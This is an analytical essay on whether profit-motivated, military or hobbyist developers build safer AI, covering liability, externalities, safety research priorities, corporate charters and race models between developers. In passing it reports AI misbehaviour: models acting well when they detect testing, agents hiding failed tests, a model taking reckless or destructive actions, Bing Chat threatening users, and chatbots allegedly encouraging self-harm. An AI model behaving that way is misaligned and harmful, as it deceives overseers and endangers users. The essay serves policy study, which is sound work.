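# Do profit-motivated developers build safer AI than military or hobbyist developers?

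## Who builds AI, and what would make one kind of developer safer?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as writing text, recognising objects in pictures or planning a series of actions. Companies build it to sell, armed forces and their contractors build it to fight and to run their own affairs, and hobbyists build it because they want it to exist. People who worry about AI disagree over which of these groups is most careful. Some expect a company to be careful because a bad product loses customers and brings lawsuits, while others expect it to cut corners to reach the market before a rival. There are also arguments on both sides for armies, which have discipline and test ranges but also secrecy and haste, and for volunteers, whose work anyone can inspect or misuse.

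*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, contrasts AI with nuclear energy, which private firms entered late. European academics had the first ideas, the US government built the weapons in the Manhattan Project, and companies started running power plants only after the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Companies are leading AI development while researchers are still finding out what the technology can do, so if the profit motive makes developers careless or careful, it does so from the start.

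### Three kinds of developer

A commercial developer is a company that builds AI mainly to earn revenue, whatever mission it also states. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a current example. The definition doesn't depend on stated missions because companies rarely mention profit in them. GCRI's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* covers 72 projects aiming at AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, and the corporate projects among them rarely gave profit as a goal.

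A military developer is an armed force, defence agency or defence contractor that builds or adapts AI for military use. One example is the US Department of Defense, which runs GenAI.mil, a platform where staff can submit questions and documents to AI models. The department planned it for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). By July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026).

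A hobbyist developer is a person or volunteer group working without the backing of a company or government. OpenClaw, a program that carries out computer tasks for its user, began as a hobbyist project. Peter Steinberger built the prototype in an hour, according to Fortune (2026).

These groups overlap, sometimes within a single product. Every model on GenAI.mil comes from a company: Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok, which began at Elon Musk's xAI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also runs company models on its classified systems, and that it was replacing Anthropic's after a dispute over limits on their use. Companies do some of the military adaptation themselves. A contract document reported on by The Intercept (2026) lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed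 for national security use, among OpenAI's duties. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* also promises the government help from company engineers with security clearances. By the definitions above, OpenAI is a military developer when it works on a Mission Model, even though its work on ChatGPT makes it a commercial one.

Companies also give away open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine their behaviour) anyone can download, run and change. The training code and data may stay private, unlike the code of open-source software, which anyone may read, use and modify under a free licence. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how widely people adopt open models, lists Meta, Google, Microsoft, DeepSeek and the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba among the leading organisations. OpenAI has published open weights too. The US military and defence contractors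 took an interest in them because they could run the models offline and customise them, according to the WIRED article that CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) summarises. So a contractor and a hobbyist can each modify their own copy of a model that a company trained.

Hobbyists rely on companies. OpenClaw's website carries the slogan "Nobody's business model", and users there describe running the program on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or through a paid subscription to Anthropic's Claude. Others start from models with open weights, such as Qwen. By mid-2026 developers had put 151,448 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and were adding roughly 180 to 210 a day, according to a Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes.

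Cost explains most of this dependence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that building a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) uses the research group Epoch AI's list of notable models. Companies built 87 of the 95 models listed for 2025 and universities built one, while most of the rest came from collaborations between the two. None of the organisations named for that year is an armed force or a volunteer group.

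Epoch AI picks the models on its list by hand, and the list would not include a secret military model. But Vincent reported that in September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that the department had made a mistake by relying on a single model, and that his remedy was to take on more suppliers. This suggests that the department had no comparable model of its own. Armed forces do train narrower systems, for instance to pick out vehicles in drone footage. But militaries and hobbyists usually adapt a company's work when they want a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time.

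Comparing the sectors is harder when a military or hobbyist system is built on a model that a company trained. The company's training may be partly responsible for the system's good behavior, while bad behavior may come from that training, the later adaptation, or the task the system was given.

### What "safer" can mean

"Safer" can mean causing fewer accidents in use. Current systems fabricate information, write faulty code and give misleading advice. Bengio and colleagues point out that agents, which act on their own, leave people less time to step in before an error does damage.

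A developer can also be safer by giving less help to people who intend harm, such as fraudsters, hackers and people trying to make biological weapons. Developers try to withhold that help with safeguards: training, filters, monitoring and limits on access.

The remaining danger is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. In the worst case, the system escapes human control altogether.

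Not everyone separates accidents from misalignment. Bengio and colleagues group accidents and loss of control under "malfunctions", and CNAS uses "misalignment" for everything from a misread instruction to a highly autonomous system with its own objectives. The distinction is useful in practice, though, because testing can miss misalignment more easily than unreliability. An unreliable system makes mistakes in the laboratory as well as in the field, so enough realistic testing will reveal most of them. A misaligned system might behave well whenever it can tell that it is being tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A developer with an excellent testing department could therefore be very good at preventing accidents and still have little idea whether its systems are misaligned.

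Misuse is harder to define for military AI, because harming people is sometimes the purpose. A targeting system that helps its operators hit a lawful target has worked as its developer intended, whatever one thinks of the war. For weapons, the comparison has to be limited to harm outside that purpose: strikes on the wrong people, unlawful use, capture by an enemy, or action that no commander ordered. Counting all military harm as a safety failure would decide the comparison against military developers, no matter how carefully they built their systems.

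A developer can do well in one of these senses and less well in another. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as a web page, hoping the agent will follow them. That is a real gain against people who intend harm. But in tests of the model's own conduct, it did slightly worse than an earlier one, Claude Mythos Preview, and it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. Anthropic also found that it behaved better than other developers' models, so "less well" here means compared with Anthropic's own earlier model.

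The senses of "safe" differ much more when a developer releases a model openly. Publishing a model's weights doesn't change its error rate. But the developer can never recall the copies, and other people can more easily remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors it, as Bengio and colleagues explain. A hobbyist group could publish a model that makes fewer mistakes than a company's but is far more useful to a criminal.

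### Risk per system and total risk

"Safer" is also ambiguous about quantity. It may refer to each system a sector builds, or to everything the sector adds to the danger in the world. In rough form:

total expected harm = number of uses × chance of failure per use × average harm per failure

A more reliable system can still fail more times in total if it performs more tasks. Suppose a company's system fails once in a million tasks and performs a billion tasks a day, while a hobbyist's fails once in a thousand and performs a hundred thousand a day. The company's system is a thousand times more reliable, but it fails 1,000 times a day, compared with 100 for the hobbyist's.

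The more capable a model is, the more harm each failure does. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, which the company thought was the best-aligned model it had released up to then. Anthropic still rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It estimates how likely the model is to attempt something harmful, and separately how likely such an attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. Mythos Preview was much better than its predecessors at software engineering and at getting around restrictions, and people used it with more autonomy, so a harmful attempt would have been more likely to succeed and could have done more damage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company's comparison with a seasoned mountain guide, whose clients may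 be in more danger than a careless novice's because the guide's skill takes them on harder climbs.

The assessment covers only misalignment, not honest mistakes or intentional misuse. It also leaves out the dangers of outside use, because Anthropic had not put the model on general release.

The sectors differ greatly in reach. GenAI.mil has 1.7 million users, while Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that almost one billion people were using general-purpose AI, nearly all of it from companies. Hobbyists' reach is harder to measure. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which analysed Hugging Face's complete download history, found that companies' share of downloads fell from about 70 per cent before 2022 to 37 per cent in 2025, while unaffiliated individuals' share rose from 17 to 39 per cent. Downloads are only a proxy for use, and many of the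 individuals' uploads are repackaged company models. Groups that mainly repackage other people's models to make them cheaper or easier to run accounted for more than 22 per cent of recent downloads.

A hospital choosing an AI system needs to know the risk of that system, while a government deciding what sort of developer to encourage needs to know the total risk from all such developers' systems. Developers that want to sell their systems may test them better, but they also build more capable models and attract more users. The profit motive could therefore lower the risk of each system and still raise the total.

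### Why a raw comparison misleads

Incident counts are a poor way to compare the safety of AI from different sectors. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to AI News, which cites Stanford HAI's index. These totals don't show whether AI became more dangerous, because there is no matching count of how often AI was used, and reporting habits change. Splitting the totals by sector would add more serious problems.

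The sectors build different things. The median model that people downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025 had 406 million parameters, according to Longpre and colleagues, while Stanford HAI puts the largest reported models at around a trillion. Many small models could do little damage even if their makers took no care.

Conditions of use also differ, even for similar models. One US official told Vincent that GenAI.mil did not allow staff to build agents or connect the AI to an email inbox, and that 20 minutes with Claude at home replaced four hours of work on government systems. An AI without access to an inbox can't delete it, so a low accident rate on GenAI.mil would partly reflect these restrictions. An outsider would struggle to tell whether they came from prudence or from slow government software purchasing.

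The sectors also differ in how much outsiders can see, so one can look dangerous because it is more open. Stanford HAI found that companies released 80 of 2025's 95 notable models without training code, and that the most capable models were the least transparent. Military work is even more opaque. When The Intercept reported on the OpenAI contract, a government lawyer said the document was not the final version but could give no firm date for supplying the right one. Hobbyist projects distort the count of problems in both directions, because anyone can find and publicise a flaw in open code, but failures and misuse of an open-weight model on a private computer may go unnoticed.

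Selection effects can also mislead, and they are harder to notice. They are differences between groups that come from who joins or what gets reported, rather than from the group's own influence. If engineers who already care about safety prefer to work at large companies, those companies will look careful even if the profit motive has no effect on safety. In 2020, GCRI found two clusters of corporate projects, one that was active on safety and professed to benefit humanity, and another of small private firms that were not active on safety. Both presumably wanted revenue, so something else, perhaps size or the founders' convictions, explains the difference. Even this contrast is uncertain, because GCRI used only public information and some firms may have worked on safety without publicizing it.

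An ideal experiment would isolate the effect of the setting by randomly assigning equally skilled teams to a company, a military unit or a volunteer project. Every team would get the same base model, budget, deadline and task, and its system would go to similar users with similar permissions. Independent testers with full access to every system would separately measure accidents, help to malicious users and signs of misalignment, per use and weighted by severity.

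Such an experiment would still measure only the risk per system. Companies build the strongest models because they expect to sell them, so capability and reach depend partly on the kind of developer. Holding both constant shows who takes more care with the same system, but leaves out much of the profit motive's effect on total risk.

Nobody has run a controlled experiment comparing developers from these sectors. The closest real-world substitute is to compare how a company, a contractor and a hobbyist each modified the same open-weight model. But they each chose that model for their own purposes, which introduces selection effects. They also started from the same original training, so the comparison shows how they treat a company's work but very little about how they would build a frontier model themselves.

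## When does safety pay for a company?

Without an experiment, the argument about commercial developers is mostly about what a company gains when its AI is safe and loses when it isn't. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, gave the first full account of these incentives in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They started from the ordinary economics of product safety. If a company knows how dangerous its product is, and its customers also know and care, a dangerous product will sell badly or at a low price, so the company will fix it without being forced to. Lawsuits and regulation are for cases where customers know too little or the product hurts someone else.

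Askell and colleagues mostly treated companies as if they wanted only money, though they didn't believe this. People at AI companies have other motives, which usually favour caution, so the assumption gives something close to the worst case. Askell and colleagues also warned that people who expect companies to act only for profit may help to bring that about.

### Who pays for which kind of safety

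Business customers pay mainly for fewer accidents. A bank that uses AI to process loan applications loses money when the system makes mistakes, and it can compare error rates before it signs a contract. It will also pay for protection against misuse that targets the bank, such as prompt injection that tricks an agent into leaking account details. It has much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a stranger design a weapon. Customers care about misalignment when it spoils their work, such as when an agent hides a failed test, but misalignment that nobody has detected can't affect which supplier they choose.

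A company's reputation can also suffer when its products harm people who aren't its customers, which gives the company some reason to prevent misuse as well as accidents. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which at its launch adopted an alter ego called Sydney and threatened users. Everyone knew Bing Chat was Microsoft's product, but when several companies' AI systems interact and something goes wrong, outsiders may not know whom to blame, and then no company's reputation suffers much.

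The threat of lawsuits works best where there is an identifiable victim and a provable cause, which usually means an accident. It can also push companies towards problems that have little to do with safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reports that model developers faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits by spring 2025. The threat can also discourage companies from researching how their products might go wrong because, as Delaney and colleagues point out, a company that has done this research may look more negligent if something later does.

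Insurers could charge careless developers higher premiums, turning a rare loss into a yearly cost. To set those premiums, they need to estimate how often losses happen and how large they are. Estimating this is feasible for common accidents, harder for misuse, and close to guesswork for an AI system that escapes human control. CNAS recommends that the US government help AI insurance markets emerge, which suggests that insurers were not yet putting much pressure on developers in May 2026.

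Regulators can reward all three kinds of safety, because they can require tests for dangers that no customer would pay to avoid. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of some general-purpose models. But a company gains from passing even a bad test. Delaney and colleagues worry that companies will design evaluations that look rigorous but are easy to pass, and that outside testers who depend on companies for work will be tempted to do the same.

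Potential recruits are the people most likely to reward a company for working on misalignment. Few customers will notice progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, but AI researchers will. Delaney and colleagues think this progress helps with hiring. How much it helps a company depends on how many of the researchers it wants to hire would turn down a less careful employer.

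Investors reward safety when it protects the value of their shares. They therefore reward a company for preventing failures that would lose sales or bring fines, but not for preventing harm that it would never have to pay for. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing includes little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus is supposed to warn investors, so this imbalance doesn't prove that Anthropic is indifferent to other people. But it gives investors far more help in pricing their own risks than in pricing other people's.

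### A $20 million fix

Suppose a company's AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, and a fix costing $20 million a year would halve that chance. The fix prevents half a percent of $10 billion, which is $50 million a year in expectation. It is clearly worth having. But a company that cares only about money compares the $20 million with the part of the loss that it would bear itself, through lost sales, damages, fines and so on. It buys the fix only if

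share of the loss it bears × $50 million ≥ $20 million

so it must bear at least 40%. If it would bear 30%, the fix saves it $15 million, and it leaves the system as it is. Everyone together is then $30 million a year worse off than they could have been.

The other 70% of the loss is an externality, meaning it falls on people other than those who make the decision. Askell and colleagues compare it to a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver who bought it. Similarly, courts buy software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and defendants suffer if the software is biased. Other harms are too spread out for any one victim to sue over. If AI-generated text makes people trust everything online a little less, the harm can't be traced to a single company.

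Courts can't solve this by making the company pay for everything if the loss is more than the company is worth. Take a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is the same as before, $100 million a year, and halving the chance still saves $50 million. But a company worth $10 billion can lose only $10 billion, so the fix is worth just $500,000 a year to its owners. Askell and colleagues give this in a footnote as a reason to expect companies to give too little weight to the worst accidents. It applies less to the leading companies now than it did in 2019, because some of them may be worth trillions. The owners of a company worth that much would bear a $1 trillion loss in full, but even that company couldn't pay for a loss of human control over AI.

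The company also has to know about the danger. If its engineers put the chance of failure at 0.1% instead of 1%, the fix seems to save only $5 million, and even a company that expected to bear the whole loss would turn it down.

Safety research also needs computing power, and it uses the same chips that serve customers and train stronger models. In the model from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), extra computing power for safety must come from customers, who get less service, or from research, which delays better products. Anthropic describes its computing power as a single pool and reports that demand has historically exceeded capacity, so any chip it gives to safety could have earned revenue elsewhere. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superhuman AI over four years. By the following year it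 had disbanded the team that did this work.

### Why AI is a hard case

Some industries that make many dangerous products have acceptable safety records. Askell and colleagues mention drug companies, which also profit from being early to market. They attribute this record to regulation, lawsuits and customers already making drug companies bear much of the cost of failure. They give several reasons to expect less of this pressure in AI, in addition to externalities and the limits on what a company can pay.

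Customers can't inspect an AI system to judge how safe it is. Airline passengers can't evaluate an aircraft's software either, but neural networks are harder to evaluate because even specialists struggle to explain their decisions. Customers could wait to see which products fail, as they might with printers, but that works poorly when a failure can't be undone.

Companies and regulators don't know enough to be sure a system is safe either, because there are far too many possible inputs to test. A company may sincerely believe that its system is safe and be wrong. This has become a bigger problem since 2019 because models can now sometimes distinguish tests from real use.

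Writing good rules for AI requires detailed technical knowledge, and companies can move to another country if they dislike the rules. A rule that takes years to write may also arrive after the technology has changed. Askell and colleagues were as worried about bad regulation as about too little regulation, since bad rules can increase the danger.

Their last reason is more speculative. If progress came in a sudden leap, one company might be years ahead of everyone else, with a system it could use to undermine competitors or seize resources. It would then have little need to please customers. Courts would not help either if a resulting accident were catastrophic or the company had become too powerful for them to enforce a judgment.

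The leap hasn't happened in that form, and governments have passed some rules since 2019. The information problem seems to me the most durable part of the analysis, because it weakens nearly every other incentive.

### Different customers, different demand

How much safety a company can sell depends on its customers. CNAS distinguishes four markets for AI: businesses, consumers, governments, and the developer's own internal use. Businesses and governments tend to avoid risk, so a company that relies on their contracts has a commercial reason to be careful. Consumers know less about the products they use, and more of the harm from those products falls on other people.

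Consumers may even want a product that harms them. Strauss and colleagues describe lawsuits against Character.ai, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to them. The plaintiffs say the chatbots are designed to be addictive. A company that earns more when people keep talking to its chatbot has no simple commercial reason to make it less absorbing. Strauss and colleagues add that Meta later loosened its limits on romantic role-play despite these lawsuits.

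When a company uses its models internally, no outside customer can complain or take their business elsewhere. The company might use them to target advertisements better or to develop the next model. CNAS thinks this market could hide misuse and misalignment from governments, and wants companies to disclose the most serious risks of internal use. It may also be the most important market. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic would suffer from its own model's mistakes, so it has some reason to prevent them even without pressure from customers.

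CNAS based its analysis on desk research and dozens of confidential interviews, and it doesn't claim to have shown that any business model makes AI safer. It does show why "the profit motive" is too broad a category. A company that sells to hospitals and one that sells companionship to teenagers both want revenue but will earn it in different ways.

### What companies choose to study

If incentives work as described, companies should publish plenty of safety research that also improves their products and little that doesn't. Delaney and colleagues looked for this pattern at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They collected 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse, and assigned each to the category that fitted best. They also considered what each kind of research would offer a company in reputation, regulatory compliance and usefulness.

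| Research area | Papers | Main commercial considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Interpretability | 19 | Attracts researchers; may help to satisfy rules on explaining decisions |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Prevents embarrassing behaviour and opens higher-stakes markets |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Provides evidence for regulators and customers |
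| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 | Limits on it could make agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | Makes products more reliable, though some methods are still very theoretical |
| Safety by design | 2 | Any pay-off is distant |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with privacy rules |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 | Risks bad publicity, new regulation and evidence of negligence |
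| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Useful, but blame for failures is hard to assign |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | Could let a company use models it doesn't fully trust |

The largest category shows how well safety and profit can fit together. It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Researchers first developed this method as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots much more useful. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour methods like this over more speculative ones in the same category, because the benefits come sooner.

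They named three research areas that companies had little reason to take up: deliberately misaligned test models, interacting AI systems, and safety by design (finding ways to build AI that is safer from the start). All three concern dangers that ordinary customers rarely see.

The counts are limited evidence because companies keep some safety research private, especially robustness work that would help attackers. The search also missed relevant work that DeepMind had published on interacting systems, because of its rules for including papers. Interpretability fits a profit-based explanation less well. Anthropic alone wrote 12 of the papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may explain this better than commercial incentives do.

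In a larger count in 2025, Strauss and colleagues gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used an AI model to pick out 1,178 about safety and reliability. After adjusting for shared authorship, they found that these papers made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'.

Company and university papers focused on different problems, though. Hallucinations, coding errors and other inaccuracies featured in about 1.6% of company papers and 0.8% of university papers. For misinformation and related abuses such as spam and phishing, the figures were about 0.5% and 1.5%. Economics would predict this difference, because customers notice inaccuracy, while much of the harm from misinformation falls on others. The numbers are small (24 company papers on inaccuracy and 8 on misinformation)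 and come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts.

Strauss and colleagues also think, more broadly, that companies study models in the laboratory too much and deployed products too little, partly because of a preoccupation with unlikely future catastrophes. Profit alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, since companies that cared only about visible faults would be expected to focus on deployed products. Employees' convictions presumably explain some of the focus on laboratory research, as does the legal risk of publishing evidence that one's own product harms people.

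Profit can't fully explain why some safety research is neglected either. Delaney and colleagues include agent foundations, the attempt to define ideas such as agency and optimisation mathematically, under safety by design. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, had long championed this approach but had moved away from it by 2024 because it doubted that results would come in time.

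### The case for profit, and the case against

The main advantage of the profit motive is that it works even when managers don't care about the public, because they will still fix faults that drive customers away. Customers also find faults that testing would not have revealed, and their payments fund the fixes. Companies can profit from trust too. Delaney and colleagues point out that more robust systems can be used in surgery, driverless cars and other areas where buyers won't accept an unreliable product. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for decades has a lot to lose by cheating them once.

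This argument is strong for accidents that hurt paying customers, but it gets weaker as the harm falls less on them, and the trillion-dollar example shows where it fails. A company will fix frequent, visible faults because it pays for them. It has less reason to prevent a rare catastrophe, which costs it little in expectation and may never happen during the current managers' careers.

Critics also doubt that companies with better motives can last. Training a frontier model takes a lot of capital, and investors prefer companies that they expect to earn the most. A company that spends more on safety than it gets back also has less left for chips. Over time, on this view, only companies that put profit first remain at the frontier. Delaney and colleagues left companies' values out of their analysis partly for this reason, although reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for founding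 all three companies. The argument holds only if rivals are close enough to gain ground whenever a company spends extra on safety. A company with a comfortable lead, or with investors who share its aims, can spend some money on safety without earning it back.

Companies' commitment to safety may be mostly marketing. If customers can't check how safe a model is, a company can win their trust by talking about safety, which is much cheaper than making the model safe. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people working on safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight, and that spending on them was tiny compared with spending on more powerful systems. The estimate is rough, and a count of safety staff can miss engineers who make products safer as part of their ordinary work. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even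 as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, reported in July 2026 that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments as their models grew stronger. One would expect this if the commitments had cost little to make but later became expensive to keep.

A better test of sincerity is whether a company gives up money for safety. Anthropic did so in April 2026 when it withheld Mythos Preview from public release because the model was so good at finding security flaws. Even that decision is ambiguous evidence, since potential customers also learned from the announcement how capable the model was.

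### What charters and founders can change

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, a legal form for companies that promise to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, states that the company must weigh its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

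A public benefit charter gives directors room to refuse money. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the point with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit charter is meant to free directors from that obligation. In the $20 million example, a company with such a charter that bears 30% of the loss could buy the fix even though it would cost shareholders a net $5 million a year.

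But the charter doesn't require Anthropic to pay for the fix. Experts told Ortutay that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Its stated purpose is broad and has already changed once. Willison (2026) found in the company's incorporation papers that the 2021 version referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the duty to balance interests could lead some investors to value the shares less.

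Much therefore depends on who controls the board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the directors. The founders hold a special share that gives them 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and regards it as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Before the October filing, Fortune (2026) reported on a law paper that found another weakness in the Trust, which is that a supermajority of investors could end it.

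Founders who care about safety can use this power to protect it from impatient shareholders, but the power would also shield them from shareholders if they stopped caring. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to find out whether anyone would still have the authority to pause a release after the company missed a revenue target.

Good intentions also don't change the conditions a company works under. Founders can't make customers pay for safety they can't see, a charter doesn't help engineers identify misaligned models, and neither binds competitors. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too.

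## Does competition cut safety, and would a single government project avoid that?

A company that slows down alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. Some people propose ending this competition by putting the most powerful AI under a single government project. Whether that would help depends on how competition reduces safety. Several researchers have studied this with mathematical models of a race, in which the advantage of being first is large enough to tempt each side to trade safety for speed.

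### Two teams in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

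Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by choosing a level below s − d, which gives it a payoff of just under s − d. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s. Undercutting therefore pays when

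s − d > (1 − e)s, or s > d/e

So the leader's safety level can be at most d/e, capped at 1. If it takes any more care, the rival will cut its own precautions and overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity (e) of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without giving its rival a reason to undercut it, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.3, the rival could win with safety just under 0.1, and would prefer that small chance of success to a certain loss. With the same lead and e = 0.25, the leader can choose 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. The rival would have to drop to 0.6 to win, and letting the leader win is worth just as much to it (0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6). If enmity were no greater than the lead, the leader could be completely safe.

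The leader wins in all these cases. The rival makes the outcome more dangerous just by being close behind.

The result assumes that the slightest advantage decides the race, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that precautions always slow developers down. These are strong assumptions, and the last is often false, as training on human feedback shows. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the same example in *An Alien Mind* and writes that the company's concrete progress on alignment has generally been tied to general progress in AI. A race gives developers no reason to skip a precaution that also improves the product.

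The teams in this model have at least some reason to be careful, because a team that cuts safety makes its own victory worth less. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a bleaker model, in which the risk of catastrophe lowers every player's payoff. The risk then cancels out when a player decides how soon to deploy, so even a much worse catastrophe wouldn't make anyone wait. The models differ on whether a developer thinks its own care changes the odds of catastrophe. A developer that expects catastrophe to be equally likely whoever wins has little reason to hold back.

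### Do states mind losing more than companies do?

Enmity is probably higher between rival states than between rival companies. When a company loses, its staff can find jobs with the winner, and its investors may already own shares in both. A state that loses has no comparable way to share in the victory, and it may fear that the winner will dominate it militarily. Some states might even prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, which would put enmity (e) above 1, a case Armstrong and colleagues left out.

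Higher enmity could cancel out the benefit of a national project. Suppose a government merges its country's AI companies, doubling their lead over a foreign rival from 0.2 to 0.4. If the merger also turns a commercial rivalry with e = 0.25 into a military one with e = 1, the level of safety the leader can maintain falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The merger improves safety only if it increases the lead by a larger factor than the enmity.

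But this example assumes that the companies' race was only commercial. If the two governments already treated it as a contest between states, e was 1 from the start, and doubling the lead would double the level of safety the leader could sustain, from 0.2 to 0.4. Bengio and colleagues report that governments increasingly see AI as strategically important, and that countries may face their own trade-off between speed and safety, especially if they think others aren't taking comparable precautions. So it matters how much enmity a national project would add, which nobody has measured.

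### When it is dangerous to know how close a rival is

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more. They compared teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 3.

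| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 40% |
| Only their own | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's | 30% | 54% |

Teams that know only their own capability take risks when it is low, while teams that know everyone's capability take risks when the top two are close. Here, a close race between the top two is more common than a winner with low capability. The effect of adding teams is less consistent than the table suggests. If capability mattered much more to winning than corner-cutting did, and teams knew only their own capability, adding teams would make the race safer, because the winner would be less likely to be a weak team taking large risks.

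Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, added luck to the two-team version. In their model, the team with the higher score is more likely to win but can lose. They call a race decisive when a small advantage nearly guarantees victory. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case, in which any advantage guarantees it.

Teams that learn they are far apart in capability can relax, while teams that learn they are close race harder. In a decisive race, the pressure to race harder is the stronger effect, so open knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy. When luck matters more, cutting corners improves a team's chances less, and open knowledge becomes safer than secrecy. With enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, the switch came at a decisiveness of about 6, on a scale from 0 to infinity. It was still safest for teams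 to know nothing, even about their own capabilities, but every real developer knows something about its own.

AI development is probably more decisive if progress comes from running known methods on more computing power than if it depends on finding the right new idea. Pachocki describes AI progress over several years as mainly a matter of computing power. If that's right, it is more dangerous for close rivals to know exactly where they stand. Secrecy can also do harm. Emery and colleagues think the US put speed before safety when it built the first atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got.

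They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the losers' precautions matter too, the risk rises over the plausible range, partly because losers tend to be weaker teams that cut more corners and partly because each team leaves some of the safety work to the others. This seems closer to commercial AI, where the second- and third-best models also have many users.

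### More firms, more money and a cautious government

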